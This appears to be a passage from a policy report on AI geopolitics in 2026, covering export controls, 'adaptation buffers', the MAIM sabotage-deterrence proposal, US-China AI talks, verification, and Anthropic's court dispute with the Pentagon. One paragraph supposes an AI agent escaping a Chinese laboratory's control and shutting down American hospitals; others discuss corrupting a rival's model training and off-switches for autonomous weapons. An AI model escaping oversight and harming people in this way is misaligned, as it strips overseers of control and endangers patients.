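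China could also cut off its customers. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. A country that has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, but it would have no guarantee of getting the next one.

### The rules in December 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before releasing it more widely. The order did not prevent the dispute over Fable ten days later. ChinaTalk quotes a description of the resulting system as a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime, because companies now know what may happen if they ignore a request.

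The Commerce Department's November rule on remote computing is aimed at people who rent chips to train or run a model, not those who pay to ask Fable questions.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the government had to improvise with export controls because the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) called on Congress in August to define when the government may shut down a model. Without such a law, the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one in June, and the recipient would again have to guess how to satisfy the government.

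## Defence, deterrence and agreements between governments

Barriers to access have delayed hostile governments but have not stopped them from getting strong AI. Other proposals assume that rivals will have it, and are meant to limit the damage or give those rivals reasons to hold back.

### Repairing systems before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time before a dangerous ability spreads beyond the leading developers an "adaptation buffer", and thinks governments should use it to strengthen defences. Like Pilz and colleagues, Toner expects any fixed level of ability to keep getting cheaper, so trying to stop its spread permanently would fail. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little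 uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, and that they worked as well as they did because nobody can build the weapons without enriched uranium.

To defend against hacking, Toner suggests training the staff of power and water companies, putting the best models into widely used security software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological threats, the suggestions include checks on DNA orders, vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of dangerous models, and can use it better if tests show early which abilities are coming. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more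 work of this kind alongside efforts to control what AI models can do.

Some of these measures work better than others against a government. Checks on DNA orders would hardly slow down a state with its own laboratories, while masks and vaccines protect people no matter who released the virus. Fixing software flaws also helps against every attacker, though an intelligence agency may have a better model that finds new ones. Toner says the argument for adaptation buffers covers only fixed levels of ability, and regards export controls on chips as more realistic when the aim is to limit how many players can train frontier models. Adaptation buffers therefore protect more fully against terrorists than against a rival government that keeps improving its models.

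Project Glasswing was the first large test of the idea, and defenders have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by its AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The fixed share is therefore about 4 percent, though the true share may be higher because maintainers can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger.

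Organisations with large paid teams, such as the makers of Firefox, have done better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). But a small open-source project may have only a few volunteers to read reports of flaws, and its users still have to install each fix.

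Attackers exploit only a small share of public security flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November and cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent, much the same share as before. If the share is steady and the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. These figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, which probably include many of the most skilled attacks by states.

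Partial repair gives less protection than one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 1,000 flaws, defenders fix 600 of them during the buffer, and an attacker then uses a model to find ten of the original 1,000 at random. The chance that at least one of the ten still works is more than 99 percent. If defenders fix 950, the chance is still about 40 percent.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, or the repairs too difficult, to prevent serious harm. Generous and colleagues describe another obstacle, a deep reluctance to pay for protection against threats that may never appear. Even so, repairs are worth making whether or not the restrictions on AI hold, and no other government has to agree to them.

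### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Toner was replying to Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep dangerous models from terrorists but propose deterrence between rival great powers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start by secretly corrupting the training of a model, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A government that expected this would have little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

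The threat of sabotage or attack gives some power to governments that are behind in AI. Russia cannot build a frontier model, but its hackers might be able to damage one, and it has missiles that could reach a data centre. If the threat is believable, a country does not need the best AI to avoid domination by whoever has it.

There is no direct evidence that MAIM works, because no government is known to have sabotaged another's frontier model. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian equipment without starting a war. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger, secret programme. Unlike the United States and China, neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

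Critics doubt that a rival could tell when to act. Satellites can show how big a data centre is and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. A decisive advance might also come from a better algorithm that needs no new buildings. Suppose 40 large AI projects are under way and one is a bid for dominance. If a rival's spies recognise a real bid 80 percent of the time and wrongly suspect a harmless project 5 percent of the time, they should expect about two false alarms and have a one in five chance of missing the real bid.

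Security measures that would stop a state from stealing a model's weights would also stop its spies from learning what the model can do. A government that protects its laboratories well may therefore frighten its rivals more. Hendrycks and colleagues want strong security against terrorists, so their proposal would require some other way to reassure rival governments.

Sabotage could also lead to war. A government that lost a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars might strike back, especially if it believed that falling behind in AI threatened its survival. Because sabotage can be secret, the government might also blame the wrong country, or mistake an ordinary fire or a failed training run for an attack. Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution among the ways AI could undermine deterrence, since an aggressor has little to fear if nobody can prove who attacked.

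These objections apply more strongly to bombing than to hacking. Governments already break into each other's networks without going to war, so they may tolerate covert sabotage up to a point. But a covert attack that delays a project by a few months would not stop a determined government, which could restore the model from a copy. MAIM is quite plausible as a description of what frightened governments might do, but much less convincing as a source of stability.

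### What governments have agreed

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published statements afterwards. This was a valuable precedent, but it required little of either side, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The statements also don't address how much an officer may rely on AI. If an AI system reports incoming missiles and a president has six minutes to respond, there may be no real chance to question the report. Russia and North Korea were not part of the exchange.

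UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, began in Geneva in 2014. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to continue discussing the subject, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus voting against. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

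The main objection to a treaty is that the governments most likely to use such weapons aggressively are the least likely to accept or obey it. It is also hard to define what a treaty would ban. A Russian pilot who uses terminal guidance still chooses the tank, but if that tank drives behind a barn and the software picks another one, it is harder to say who chose the target.

The United States and China resumed talks about AI in autumn 2026. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks". Four days later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, a 2026 report in The Korea Times, Bessent called the talks successful. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026)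 described them as candid and constructive. When Trump and Xi met at the White House later that month, they agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

On 10 November, Bessent described plans for a wider dialogue on "superintelligence", which the two presidents were to advance at a meeting in Shenzhen the following week. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American side expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human command. Neither government had offered to limit its military AI or its hacking.

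Still, an alert system could be useful. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory's control and began to shut down American hospitals. China would have a strong reason to tell the United States that this was an accident, and the United States would want any technical details that could help stop the agent. But a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message.

Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue since October 2019. It produced the American and Chinese essays on terrorists' use of AI, in which Chan proposed common safeguards. Participants in such meetings can test ideas that officials are not ready to propose, but cannot commit their governments to anything.

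### How anyone would check

Limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than limits on missile silos, which American satellites could count in the Soviet Union during the Cold War. A drone that needs a pilot's permission to attack may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can remove the need for permission overnight, so an inspection could be out of date by the next day.

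Large data centres are relatively easy to check. A treaty could require governments to declare them, and satellites could look for any they had not declared. This might help to enforce a limit on training frontier models, but not a ban on using AI to hack foreign power stations, since the hacking would need only a few servers in an ordinary office.

Features built into AI chips might eventually let an inspector confirm what kind of work the chips had done without seeing a company's secrets. Toner considers them potentially promising for agreements between the United States and China, though they need much more technical work. They also would not cover chips that a country made secretly or bought before the agreement.

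The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, but it may have added to the secrecy that hindered Soviet scientists. An agreement on military AI could similarly make some projects harder to staff and coordinate, even if inspectors could not catch every violation. A government that complied would still have to accept the risk that its rival did not.

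### Rules for one's own government

A government can limit its own use of AI without waiting for a rival to do the same. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that democracies need new limits because a fully automated drone army might obey an unlawful order that soldiers would refuse. Amodei wants autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal review panel might control an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority.

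Amodei would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons within the United States, including by the police. Another proposal would stop the government from buying Americans' personal data from private companies and analysing it in bulk. Current law allows this, and AI makes such analysis much more revealing.

These rules would do more to protect Americans from their own government than to protect other countries from the United States. Amodei thinks democracies have a legitimate need for autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, and gives Ukraine's defence against Russia as an example. An enemy who learned how to operate the off switch could disable the weapons. A court could review the general rules for a drone fleet before a war but could hardly approve each attack. A legal review panel might provide no restraint in a country without independent courts.

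### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to impose limits of this kind by contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 their terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and assist offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic relied entirely on the contract because it could not see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use.

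In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law.

The Pentagon's position was that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a private supplier with its own prohibitions would have what Hegseth called "veto power" over military operations. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement.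 If so, Anthropic's two limits would have ruled out little that the military wanted to do at the time, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon might declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use an emergency law to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though agencies such as the Pentagon had up to six months to replace them. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all business with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

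In a memorandum setting out the security case, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and said the company had asked for a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it for permission to make exceptions to the company's limits. In the memorandum, Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, apparently the raid that captured Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

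Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Law on supply chain risk | A narrower law about sabotage by an adversary | A broader 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person" |
| View of Anthropic's conduct | No evidence that it would sabotage Claude | Its control over Claude's design created a risk, whatever its motives |
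| View of the government's motive | Unlawful punishment for public criticism | A response to the refusal of a contract term |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model it had delivered to the Pentagon. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The judge also pointed out that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". That message and government agencies' later efforts to work with Anthropic on Mythos were hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

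The appeals court majority accepted that the Pentagon would need newer versions of Claude and that Anthropic could shape how each one behaved, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, one of the judges in the majority had called AI "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description could also apply to a model from any of Anthropic's competitors. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

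On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

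Both sides have a reasonable point. A commander needs to know that a system will work in a crisis, and voters did not choose Anthropic to make military policy. But the Pentagon could have bought another company's model without trying to cut Anthropic off from its contractors. The dispute shows that a contract with one company is a weak limit on government power. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so the military did not have to go without AI. A law like the one Amodei proposes would bind the government whichever company it used.

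### Whether seeking a lead makes conflict more likely

A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself look to another like preparations for an attack. The second country arms itself in response, the first takes this as proof of hostility, and both end up less safe. Critics say that Amodei and others who want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI are creating such a dilemma. They add that a government can oppress its own people without intending to attack anyone else, so the fact that China is an autocracy does not by itself show that it threatens the United States.

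AI is especially likely to cause such misunderstandings because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Anthropic meant Mythos Preview for defenders, but one Chinese security analyst responded that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies could look threatening to the Chinese government. Its members would share chips, deny them to adversaries and defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards. Amodei also suggests that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A Chinese official who believed this would have a strong reason to steal or sabotage American models.

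The critics' argument has limits. The Chinese state has hacked foreign governments and companies and wants control of Taiwan, so other countries have reasons to fear it beyond how it treats its own citizens. China might also keep building military AI if the United States slowed down, though other countries' responses could still make the threat worse.

Anthropic replies that a close race would be more dangerous than a large American lead, because companies that feared losing their position would test their models less before release and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The company supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead and has more influence. It also points to weak safety practices in China, where only three of 13 leading AI laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025.

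This reply's point about testing is persuasive, since a company two years ahead can delay a release by three months and still be ahead. It is less clear that a lead makes agreement easier. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. AI may be different, but a country that is far behind may see an agreement as a way to stop it from catching up.

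The leading country may not want an agreement either. When Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.
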